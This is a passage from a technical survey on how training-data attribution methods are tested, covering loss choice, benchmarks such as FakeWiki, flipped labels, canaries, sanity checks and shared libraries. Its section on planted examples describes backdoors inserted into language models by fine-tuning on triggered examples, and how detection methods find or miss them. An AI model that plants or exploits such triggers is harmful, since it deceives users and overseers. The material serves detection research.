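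The training loss causes a second problem. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient is −∇p/p. The negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), is the margin with its sign reversed, and its gradient is −∇p/(p(1 − p)). Therefore

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p/(1 − p))).

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as long, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If the model has learned f7 well, it may give v7 a probability of 0.99 wherever the document states it, and the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its log-odds length. A token with a probability of 0.2 keeps four fifths of its log-odds length. Cross-entropy therefore puts most weight on tokens the model predicts badly, such as the arbitrary item names in the routing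 documents, and least on the tokens that state the fact it has learned.

The fix replaces the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient and averages only the ten highest token scores. Yu and colleagues illustrated it on the function task with distractors at N = 50, scoring documents by the dot product of gradients:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
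| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the five values of N, the same four figures are 0.00, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.99, so either change alone usually helps less than in this example. Without distractors, the new loss alone raised average recall from 0.07 to 0.99.

Document length explains part of the difference. The distractors have about 12 tokens and the fact documents about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractors under either loss. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds token scores instead, without selecting any tokens, average recall with distractors was 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. Selecting the top ten tokens therefore fixes a problem that came partly from the design of the distractors.

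TRAK already uses the log-odds as its model output function, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of the document's tokens, which brings back the cross-entropy weighting. In the experiments with distractors, this factor was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors and below 0.01 for the fact documents, so it favoured the distractors about twentyfold and ruined the search for facts. Park and colleagues had kept the factor because it improved predictions of retrained models. On their CIFAR-2 image classifiers, removing it lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.391.

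The fix did not solve every case. On the routing rules, EK-FAC's average rose from 0.19 to 0.55 but was still far below BM25's. With distractors, TrackStar's average rose only from 0.03 to 0.13. The fix also adds a setting, the number of tokens to keep, which a developer without known sources has no direct way to choose.

Higher recall could simply mean that a method finds more text mentioning the fact. The FTRACE-TREX retraining experiment tests whether it also finds more influential examples. When 11,522 examples were removed, switching to the log-odds loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC, and from 7 to 22 for the dot product. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most 6 points in either direction. The change of loss therefore has support outside CATT, but the benefit of selecting tokens may depend on what a benchmark's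 documents look like.

The log-odds gradient predicts retraining better than the cross-entropy gradient, but its theoretical justification is weaker. An influence function estimates the effect of reweighting an example in the training loss, which is cross-entropy. When the finished model predicts a token with near certainty, the token's cross-entropy gradient is small, which accurately reflects how little the token now affects the parameters. But that gradient is a poor measure of how much the token mattered earlier in training, which may explain the log-odds gradient's better predictions.

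CATT's models also give single-token answers, and their fine-tuning was narrow enough to damage their general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored 31.5% after the function task, 19.7% after the version with distractors and 33.9% after the routing rules. The results may therefore not carry over to facts that a model learns among billions of unrelated documents.

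### FakeWiki: which source supports an answer

BM25 does well on CATT because rare words connect each query to its sources. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark that makes this shortcut less useful. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that do not exist. Three language models wrote the articles, and a filter discarded titles that seemed to match something real. Li and colleagues then continued pretraining nine open-weight models, with one to eight billion parameters each, on this text.

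Each article comes with five short questions, which the models did not see in training, and with three kinds of rewritten document:

- Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording. They count as correct sources.
- Retro-generated documents put the facts needed for the questions into a new context. They also count as correct.
- Anti-documents keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but leave out or alter the facts that answer the questions. They count as wrong.

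The anti-documents test whether a method can distinguish a passage that contains the answer from one that is only about the same thing, since a search for similar text will tend to rank anti-documents highly. Li and colleagues also asked each question in four disguised forms, for example inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. A method succeeds on a query if any correct source is in its top ten results.

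Averaged over the nine models and five forms of question, the best of eleven text-search baselines succeeded on 37.3% of queries. A method that combines text similarity with the model's internal activations reached 42.3%. A small network that Li and colleagues trained to match answers to their source articles reached 52.2%, the best result. They tested it on held-out articles, but had trained it on thousands of answers with known sources and on anti-documents labelled as wrong. Someone auditing an ordinary language model would have no such labels, so the gap between 37.3% and 52.2% may overstate the network's advantage in practice.

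FakeWiki measures support, meaning whether a document contains the information in the answer. Li and colleagues describe influence methods as addressing "a complementary causal question about training dynamics", and their baselines are all forms of text search. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish fact tracing, which looks for a source that supports a statement, from behavior tracing, which looks for the data that caused the model to produce it.

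FakeWiki's labels can conflict with a document's actual influence on a model. The models' training text included both the articles and the rewritten documents, apparently including the anti-documents. An anti-document that gives an invented explorer the wrong birthplace could push the model towards a wrong answer, and one that merely repeats her name could help the model learn who she is. An accurate influence method might give either document a large positive or negative score, but FakeWiki would count it as a mistake if the document reached the top ten. FakeWiki also counts a paraphrase as a correct source even if the model had already learned the fact from the original article and would have answered the same way without the paraphrase.

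Whether an attribution method should find documents that support a claim or the training data that caused it depends on the use. A reader checking a claim needs a supporting document, even one the model never trained on, and BM25 or a web search can find one without access to the model. A developer who wants a model to stop making a claim needs to know what caused it. Li and colleagues mention another use that depends on causes, which is checking whether a change to the training data has removed the source of an answer. Ranking documents by support cannot show this. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, models fine-tuned without any passage labelled as stating the 50 facts still answered roughly three quarters of the queries correctly.

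## Poisoned, mislabeled and inserted examples as known causes

A model can often infer a planted fact from other documents, so the documents labelled as the fact's sources are an uncertain ground truth. A tester can reduce this problem by planting a behavior that nothing else in the training data would teach. For example, ordinary photographs don't teach a classifier to call a dog a ship whenever a small sticker appears in the corner. If the classifier does this after training on 50 dog photographs with the sticker and the label "ship", those 50 photographs as a group are the cause.

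To confirm that the planted examples cause the behavior, the tester trains one model with them and one without, and checks that only the first shows the behavior. As with planted facts, the tester can then grade any number of rankings against the same list. However, the comparison measures only the combined effect of the 50 photographs, not how much each contributed, so the test can't check how a method ranks them against one another.

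### Scoring a ranking against the planted list

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples contains 10 planted ones, and a method ranks 6 of them in its top 10. Precision@10, the share of the top 10 that is planted, is 0.6. Recall@10, the share of planted examples that appear in the top 10, is also 0.6 because there are 10 planted examples. A random ranking would put 10 × 10/10,000 = 0.01 planted examples in its top 10 on average, so the chance level for both measures is 0.001.

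Neither measure depends on where the other four examples rank. Suppose the ten are at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 100, 500, 2,000 and 6,000. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each of these positions (1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.71, 0.67, 0.07 and so on), which is 0.53. A random ranking would score about 0.002. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is nearly the same quantity.

A detection curve plots the share of planted examples found against the share of the training set inspected. In this example, it reaches 60% after 0.1% of the data and 70% after 1%. Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random planted example ranks above a random clean one. The AUC here is 0.91, and a random ranking would average 0.5. The AUC can be misleading when planted examples are rare. A method that put all ten at positions 501 to 510 would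 have a higher AUC, 0.95, but an average precision of 0.01, and someone who inspected its top 500 would find none of them.

### Backdoor triggers and harmless look-alikes

The stickered dogs are a backdoor, a hidden rule that a trigger activates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted one in language models. They took 5,000 instruction-following examples, put the token "TY" in front of 5% of the prompts and changed the sentiment of those responses, then fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On 1,000 held-out prompts containing the trigger, the models responded with the planted sentiment at least 99.2% of the time, compared with 0% for models fine-tuned on clean data.

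Seven gradient-based methods, including TracIn and an influence function, had AUPRCs between 0.04 and 0.11 on this test, where chance is 0.05. RepT, the method the paper introduces, scored 1.00 on all three models. It compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and by the gradient with respect to that state at the start of the response.

A perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because "TY" separates the planted examples from the clean ones, and a text search for it would probably do about as well without using the model. *Daunce* (2025) reports, from a handful of sampled queries, that its top-ranked examples consistently included planted ones for backdoored models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. This test has the same weakness, because for these two models the trigger also appeared in a consistent sentence pattern, which a method could match without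 estimating influence.

The control for this is a set of harmless training examples that contain the same trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, added such distractors when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. The planted rule was to answer wrongly only when the prompt began with "Review Set" and also contained a note about a "calibration protocol". The training set had three parts:

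- 500 planted examples with both markers and a wrong answer;
- 500 distractors with the same kind of note, but after "Practice Set" and with the right answer;
- 4,000 clean examples without the note.

On held-out questions with both markers, the model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9% of the time. It stayed about 94% accurate when only one marker was present. These are averages over three training seeds:

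| Method | Output it explains | AUPRC | Precision in the top 5% | Distractors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.105 | 0.108 | 10.2% |
| Gradient size | – | 0.115 | 0.097 | 10.2% |
| Representation similarity | – | 0.492 | 0.673 | 21.2% |
| TRAK | Logit of the answer | 0.193 | 0.269 | 7.1% |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 0.568 | 2.9% |
| TracIn | Logit of the answer | 0.872 | 0.947 | 0.1% |

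In the second row, ranking by gradient size did no better than chance. This answers the objection that planted examples are easy to find because they are atypical and have large gradients, so TracIn's success must have another explanation. Representation similarity found many planted examples but also flagged twice as many distractors as a random ranking, which suggests that it was partly matching the note. RepT was not included in this test, so its perfect score on the easier design remains unconfirmed.

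The two TracIn rows differ only in the model output function. The wrong answer is one token in a response that includes a long explanation, so averaging the loss over the whole response probably dilutes the signal from that token. A method can therefore score low on a planted-data test because of the output the tester chose.

Changing the query provides another control, because a method that merely flags odd-looking examples would return the same ones regardless of the query and target answer. When Li and colleagues replaced the triggered wrong answer with three other combinations of query and target answer, no choice of output gave an AUPRC above 0.309, and most stayed near chance. TracIn's high score was therefore specific to the planted behavior.

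They also checked the result by deleting the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit, about 420 of which were planted. The model trained without them gave the planted answer 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% after deleting all 500 planted examples, so the roughly 80 planted examples that remained were not enough to teach the rule.

The results were weaker on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave the planted answer only 49% of the time. TracIn's AUPRC fell to 0.464, below representation similarity's 0.626. Planted examples are less reliable as ground truth when a model has only partly learned them, so testers should report the trigger's success rate alongside the detection scores.

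### Flipped labels and an example's influence on itself

To test label-noise detection, a tester changes the labels of a random fraction of the training set, trains a model on the result and ranks the examples by how likely they are to be mislabeled. The tester knows which labels were changed, but not whether a given change affected any particular prediction. If the model reproduces the wrong labels, or its accuracy on clean images falls, the noise had some effect.

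The usual ranking doesn't involve a query. It uses self-influence, which is the influence of a training example on the model's output for that same example:

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This score is high when the model relies on the example itself to predict its given label. A photograph of a dog labelled "ship" tends to score high because the rest of the training set gives that label little support. Unusual photographs with correct labels also tend to score high.

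Without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient. Grad-Cos removes the length by scoring two examples by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, point out that the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every training example gets the same self-influence score. Grad-Cos therefore can't use self-influence to detect label noise better than chance, however well it works on real queries.

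Two further results support the view that self-influence is mainly a way of finding outliers. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, flipped 10% of the labels in a 50,000-image subset of ImageNet and ranked the images by self-influence. They also measured each method's LDS on the same kinds of network:

| Method | Network | AUC for wrong labels | LDS |
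|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | ResNet-18 | 0.544 | 0.114 |
| TracIn | ViT-B/16 | 0.713 | 0.097 |
| TRAK | ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.169 |
| TRAK | ViT-B/16 | 0.801 | 0.148 |

Both methods detected wrong labels much better on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, although their LDS was slightly lower there. Success at finding wrong labels was therefore a poor guide to how well they predicted the outputs of retrained models.

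The second result is stronger evidence against using mislabeled examples to test attribution methods. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images and computed scores from untrained networks with random parameters. TRAK, TracIn and influence functions still detected the wrong labels better than chance. Zhang and colleagues see this as a way to save compute, which is reasonable for data cleaning. But an untrained network has learned nothing from the wrong labels, so detecting them this way doesn't show that a method can trace what a network learned from its training data.

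As a control, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* uses a trusted set of 5,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images as the query. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 other images, about 20% of them deliberately mislabeled, and ranked these training images by how much they harmed correct predictions on the trusted set. Random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.198 for finding the mislabeled images, and representation similarity had 0.216. TracIn scored 0.602 when it explained the logit of the correct class but 0.349 when it explained the loss. LiSSA, an approximation of the influence function, did better with the loss (0.535) than with the logit (0.421).

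They then deleted the 10% of images ranked most harmful and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit and by 1.1 points with the loss, while deleting random images lowered it. This confirms that the highest-ranked images did harm predictions. But test accuracy is measured over a whole set of images, so it doesn't show which wrong label caused a particular mistake.

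The same paper mixed 500 science questions with wrong answers and 500 with explanations copied from other questions (on the same subject and topic where possible) into 4,000 clean examples. Scores based on the answer logit or margin found the wrong answers with AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13, where chance is 0.1. The order changed for the mismatched explanations, where a simple gradient comparison scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

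### Canaries and planted errors

A canary is a unique random string, such as an invented passphrase, that a tester inserts into one or a few training documents. To confirm that the model learned the string, the tester prompts it with the first half and checks whether it supplies the second, or compares the string's probability with that of similar random strings left out of training. Recall@N then measures the share of the documents containing the string that the attribution method ranks in its top N, where N is the number of those documents.

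A random string inserted into training documents has practically no other source, so those documents are cleaner ground truth than documents stating a real fact. But BM25 should find every copy by searching for the string, without using the model. A harder test would add documents with the same surrounding text and a different string, and query the model in words that do not repeat the string's context.

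A planted error is a close relative of the canary that allows such rewording. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* mixed 900 clean examples with 100 question-and-answer pairs about silver in which "Na", the symbol for sodium, replaced the right answer. After fine-tuning on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the error on 80.3% of 150 related held-out questions, and never did so after fine-tuning on clean data. These were the AUPRCs, with a chance level of 0.10:

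| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| RepT | 0.992 |
| LoGra | 0.723 |
| TracIn | 0.702 |
| Influence function | 0.656 |
| LESS | 0.330 |
| RapidIn | 0.193 |

LoGra, TracIn and the influence function had been close to chance on the "TY" backdoor with the same model. The test design probably explains the difference. All 100 planted examples concern silver and share an odd answer, while the clean ones are general instructions, so matching the topic is enough to find many of the planted ones. The right distractors would be questions about silver with correct answers, along with questions about other metals.

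### Image generators tuned on a few pictures

Text-to-image models train on up to billions of pictures, which rules out retraining tests at full scale. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, instead tuned a pretrained generator, Stable Diffusion, on a single photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style. Tuning took about six minutes per model. They paired the photograph with a prompt containing an invented word, as in "V* cat", and used that word in later prompts to request new scenes. They removed by hand the object categories that the generated pictures did not reproduce faithfully, which left 693 categories. The process produced more than 18,000 tuned models and four million pictures.

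A method passes if it ranks the added photograph, called the exemplar, above random pictures from the original training set. However, a generated picture of the V* cat washing itself also depends on the other cats in the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their labels a "noisy but informative ground truth". A partial control is to give the untuned generator the same prompt without the invented word "V*", since features that appear in both pictures probably did not come from the exemplar.

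Tuning on one photograph also gives it far more influence than a single picture normally has. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) reuses the benchmark with 400 generated pictures as queries, and says that its results have limited relevance to larger training sets. However, Wang and colleagues report that image features trained on their benchmark still worked when they tuned generators on 100 to 1,000 unrelated pictures.

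*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* gives each generated picture several known sources. Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 pictures covering 10 subjects, 10 styles and 10 backgrounds, with 20 pictures of each. They then requested combinations, such as a watercolor of a certain Pokémon in a bamboo forest. Every generated picture therefore had 20 known sources for its subject, 20 for its style and 20 for its background. The table gives the average share of each method's top ten that came from each group:

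| Ranking | Subject | Style | Background | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Visual similarity | 22.0% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 38.2% |
| D-TRAK | 22.1% | 64.9% | 9.1% | 96.0% |

D-TRAK is a version of TRAK for image generators. The paper labels these figures Recall@10, but they are precision values. Recall could not exceed 50%, because the top ten results can include at most half of a group's 20 sources.

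Almost everything in D-TRAK's top ten was a known source, yet a tester who had planted only the backgrounds would have recorded 9.1% and judged the method poor. The style pictures may have had the most influence on the output, or D-TRAK may favour style, and a list of sources is not enough to tell which. Retraining the generator without each group of 20 pictures and measuring how much the output changes would separate the two explanations, with three extra training runs for each combination.

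## Sanity checks that need no retraining

A sanity check tests for a property that any sensible ranking should have, such as placing a dog rather than a truck at the top of the list for a photograph of a dog. Unlike tests that plant sources or causes, it doesn't require control over the training set. Most sanity checks use only the trained model, and the others need one extra model that can be reused for every method. Sanity checks therefore need the least compute of any attribution tests, but they are also the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons.

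### Random weights and saliency maps

One of these checks comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures much like some of these maps. A map can therefore look convincing without depending on the classifier at all. They proposed two tests:

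- In the parameter test, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. A method that depends on what the network learned should now give a very different map.
- In the data test, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorized them, and compares its maps with those of the normal network.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of an ImageNet classifier one block at a time, starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation between the new and original maps fell to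 about zero when they kept the signs of the scores, but not when they took absolute values, so the result depended on how they compared the maps.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognize one or the other. It reported that guided backpropagation passed on these pictures. A photograph of a single object may be a poor test, because a method can outline that object whether the network is trained or random.

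### Three tests for rankings of training examples

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied the parameter test to training-data attribution and added two tests of their own.

The identical-class test checks whether the top-ranked training example for a query is labeled with the class the model predicts for that query. The score is the share of queries that pass.

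The identical-subclass test hides some of the labels from the model:

1. assign each of the original classes at random to one of two new classes, A and B;
2. train a network that sees only the labels A and B;
3. choose queries that this network classifies correctly;
4. check whether the top-ranked training example comes from the same original class as the query.

A dog query passes only if the top example is a dog, although the network never saw the label "dog".

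The model-randomization test scores every training example twice, once with the trained network and once with an untrained network of the same design, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the weights made no difference to the ranking.

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (questions and news headlines) and two datasets of numerical tables. They used logistic regression and small neural networks, which gave 13 combinations of dataset and model, and repeated each test ten times with 500 queries. These are average success rates for some of the 14 methods:

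| Method | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Grad-Dot (dot product of gradients) | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
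| RelatIF (normalized influence function) | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Cos (cosine of gradients) | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The Fisher kernel is an influence function that replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information. Hanawa and colleagues recommend Grad-Cos, the only method that did well on all three tests.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the subclass test, Grad-Cos scored 0.97 with a convolutional network on MNIST but only 0.43 with one on CIFAR-10. Similarity across all hidden layers scored higher than Grad-Cos on both CIFAR-10 neural networks (0.50 against 0.43 and 0.71 against 0.54). The standard for passing the randomization test was loose. Similarity in the last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on one tabular dataset, while similarity across all hidden layers failed with correlations of up to 0.78.

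### "Return any example of the predicted class"

A method can pass the identical-class test without estimating the effects of training examples. For example, a rule that returns any training example labeled with the model's predicted class scores 1.00, which is higher than Grad-Cos.

The subclass test is harder for this rule, but the rule still beats some real methods. When C original classes of equal size are merged into two, the rule picks the right original class with probability 2/C, which is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on the four-topic news headlines. It would average about 0.33 over the 13 combinations, compared with 0.309 for the influence function and 0.180 for the Fisher kernel. Similarity in the last hidden layer scored 0.54 on the headlines, barely above the rule's 0.5.

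The rule would pass the randomization test if it shuffled the examples within the class it puts first, and then all the others after them, using a random seed computed from the network's weights. New weights would then give a new order. On CIFAR-10, the rankings before and after randomization would have a correlation of about 0.27 if both put the same class first, and close to zero otherwise. A useless rule would thus pass two of the three tests.

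Grad-Cos passes the identical-class test partly for a similar reason. In logistic regression, the gradient on an example is its input x multiplied by its residual r, the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labelled class. The cosine of two gradients is therefore

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and ship, and the model gives the dog query probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so that r = (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05). The residual cosine with the query is 0.96 for a training dog with r′ = (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and −0.72 for a training cat with r′ = (0.05, −0.1, 0.05). Pixel values are never negative, so neither is cos(x, x′), and the cat scores below zero however much it looks like the query.

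Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual term also separated same-class from different-class examples in a CIFAR-10 network. The residual term alone scored at about chance on the subclass test. On the class test, it mostly contributes label information, which the trivial rule also uses.

Methods that don't use the model can also do well on the subclass test. Cosine similarity between raw pixels scored 0.95 on MNIST, nearly as high as Grad-Cos, because handwritten digits of the same kind have similar pixels. This method fails the randomization test, since its correlation is exactly 1.

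### The same top examples for every query

Influence functions scored low on the class tests because they kept returning the same unusual examples. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this repetition by listing the top five training examples for each of 10,000 test images and counting the distinct examples across all the lists. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the influence function's lists contained only 4,869 distinct examples, so each appeared about ten times on average. The network gave the labels of these examples an average probability of 0.511, which suggests that many were mislabelled or atypical.

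Gradient length explains the repetition. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the dog query's gradient has length 1, and compare two training examples:

| Training example | Gradient length | Cosine with the query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Truck labelled "dog" | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

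The truck ranks first although its gradient is almost at a right angle to the query's. It will also rank high for any other query with which it has a slightly positive cosine. Such differences in length are realistic because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model gives the label a higher probability. A mislabelled photograph whose given label has a probability of 0.01 can easily have a gradient 50 times as long as that of a well-learned one at 0.98. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected only examples with extremely long gradients in their CIFAR-10 network, although such examples were scarce.

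Cosine similarity removes the lengths, so the dog now beats the truck by 0.6 to 0.05. RelatIF does the same for influence functions. Its ℓ-relative version divides the influence of a training example z on the query by the square root of z's self-influence:

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / √(∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)).

Barshan and colleagues derive this by setting a fixed limit on the total change in the model's predictions, then looking for the training example whose reweighting changes the query's loss most within that limit. An outlier reaches the limit quickly because it changes many predictions at once. With RelatIF, the top-five lists contained 26,430 different examples, with an average probability of 0.928.

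More variety is not always better. If the network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, random lists of five would contain about 31,600 different examples, more than RelatIF's lists do. The count can expose a method whose lists hardly change with the query, but it can't show that the lists are right.

Normalization raised the influence function's average on the identical-class test from 0.372 to 0.779, but the gains were uneven. The score rose from 0.24 to 1.00 on the news headlines with a neural network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12, which is about chance, on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. The likely cause of the CIFAR-10 failure is the Hessian or its approximation, because Grad-Cos scored 0.99 on the same network and differs from the normalized influence function only in leaving out the Hessian. Gradient length can't be the cause, since normalization removes its effect.

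Later work has found the same contrast by inspecting individual queries. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), with normalization the top three examples for a handwritten 5 were 5s in a similar style, while without it a mislabelled digit could rank high. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions often returned apparent outliers, while Grad-Cos returned images that looked like the query.

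### When a failure is not an error

A method that returns outliers may be reporting their effects correctly. Barshan and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they deleted the training example ranked most influential by either influence functions or RelatIF, retrained with the same seed, and measured the change in the model's parameters and training losses. Deleting the examples chosen by influence functions changed both about ten times as much as deleting those chosen by RelatIF. The outliers clearly had real effects on the model, though Barshan and colleagues did not report the effect on the test digit itself in this experiment.

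If the scores in the truck example are accurate, deleting the truck would change the dog's output more than deleting the typical dog. Normalization still ranks the typical dog first because it favors the example most specific to the query. A user may want that from an explanation, but it is the wrong ranking for finding which deletion would change the output most. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes the middle position that gradient length has a significant effect on training, but existing approximations tend to overstate it.

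Failing the identical-class test is also weak evidence of a wrong attribution. A classifier can learn from a photo of a cat on a sofa that sofas go with cats, which makes "cat" less likely for a dog on grass. Deleting that photo could lower the dog's margin, so it can be a true cause of the answer despite its label. Training images of the same class can also be harmful. When Koh and Liang examined a test image of a 7, many of the harmful training images were 7s too.

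Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests for the narrower purpose of judging explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar images were cats". They argued that users will stop trusting a model that justifies "cat" with an image of a dog. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) reused both tests in *DualView*, but fairly described them as measuring how well attribution methods work as similarity metrics.

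The subclass test also assumes that a network trained only on A and B still distinguishes dogs from the other members of their merged class. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' hidden states and found fairly clear clusters for the original classes on MNIST but vague ones on CIFAR-10. A low score on CIFAR-10 could therefore mean that the network relied on features that dogs share with frogs, so a frog image might be a correct attribution for a dog image.

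A method that fails the randomization test can't explain why two models differ, so it is unsuitable for debugging a particular model. But its top examples may still be influential, because some training examples are likely to matter to any reasonable model. Zhang and colleagues found that TRAK scores computed from untrained networks still predicted the outputs of retrained models better than chance, as measured by the LDS. An accurate attribution method can therefore produce somewhat correlated scores for trained and untrained networks.

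A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, since pure noise would produce it. A useful control would be to compute the scores from two networks trained on the same data with different seeds. If those scores are also unrelated, the change after randomization is not evidence about what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls the saliency tests necessary but not sufficient.

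### Language models

The class tests don't transfer easily to language models, because next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible classes. The equivalent of the trivial rule would be to return any passage that contains the answer, which was the weakest baseline in FTRACE.

Checking for repeated top examples is easier to transfer, and developers of language-model methods have designed their methods to avoid such repetition. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) switched from dot products to cosine similarity when tracing a text classifier's mistakes, and found that the retrieved examples tended to be closer in meaning to the query. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1 because outliers otherwise appear as top examples for many queries.

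Even after normalization, queries written from one template tend to retrieve the same passages because they share part of their gradients. TrackStar therefore also downweights the roughly 1,000 gradient components, out of 65,000, that are most typical of the task. The software library Quanda implements both the count of distinct top examples and the randomization test.

*Under the Influence* is probably the closest recent equivalent of the class tests, and it covers grammar as well as facts. It evaluates three gradient methods, including TrackStar, on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each method, it checks whether the top-ranked training text has the property that the query tests, such as a particular grammatical construction. The kind of relevance differed between grammar and facts. An identical-class test would have counted every relevant example without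 the target property as a mistake.

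## Shared libraries: OpenDataVal, dattri, Quanda and Bergson

Most of the tests so far ran on their developers' own code, data and retrained models, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, the *TRAK* and *MAGIC* papers both report an LDS for TRAK on CIFAR-10, but *TRAK* removes half of the images, while *MAGIC* removes 1% and fixes the seed. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, attribute this difficulty to researchers developing their tests independently, with different assumptions and coding details.

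A shared library reduces this problem by keeping everything except the attribution method the same. In a test on the dog photograph, all users would share:

- the training photographs, any deliberately wrong labels, and the queries;
- the trained network whose answers the methods explain;
- the networks retrained on random subsets, if the test needs them;
- hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of epochs;
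- the code that turns attribution scores into a metric.

Metric code matters because the same name can refer to different calculations. For recall, Quanda's documentation requires only one source in the top k, while CATT measures the share of sources found. Papers can also easily omit hyperparameters. When Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment from the *MAGIC* paper, they had to choose the batch size because the paper did not state it. They also chose their own value for an Adam optimizer constant that they describe as sensitive.

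### A value for the whole model or a score for one answer

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, present a library built at Columbia and Stanford for data valuation. Data valuation scores each training example by its effect on a model's overall performance, whereas the attribution methods in the earlier tests mostly explain the output on one query. Let U(S) be the accuracy on held-out examples of a model trained on the set S. The leave-one-out value of example z in the training set D is

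U(D) − U(D \ {z}).

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to the same U.

Suppose one training photograph raises the margin on the dog query by 0.1 and lowers the margin on each of two held-out cats by 0.05. Its attribution score for the dog is 0.1. If U is the average margin over the three held-out photographs, the training photograph's data value is 0. If U is accuracy and none of the three answers changes, the data value is also 0, even if the training photograph raises all three margins. When U is an average of outputs, a tester can average attribution scores over queries to get data values, but can't recover the dog's score from those values. OpenDataVal can therefore show whether a method finds good and bad training data, but not whether it explains a particular answer.

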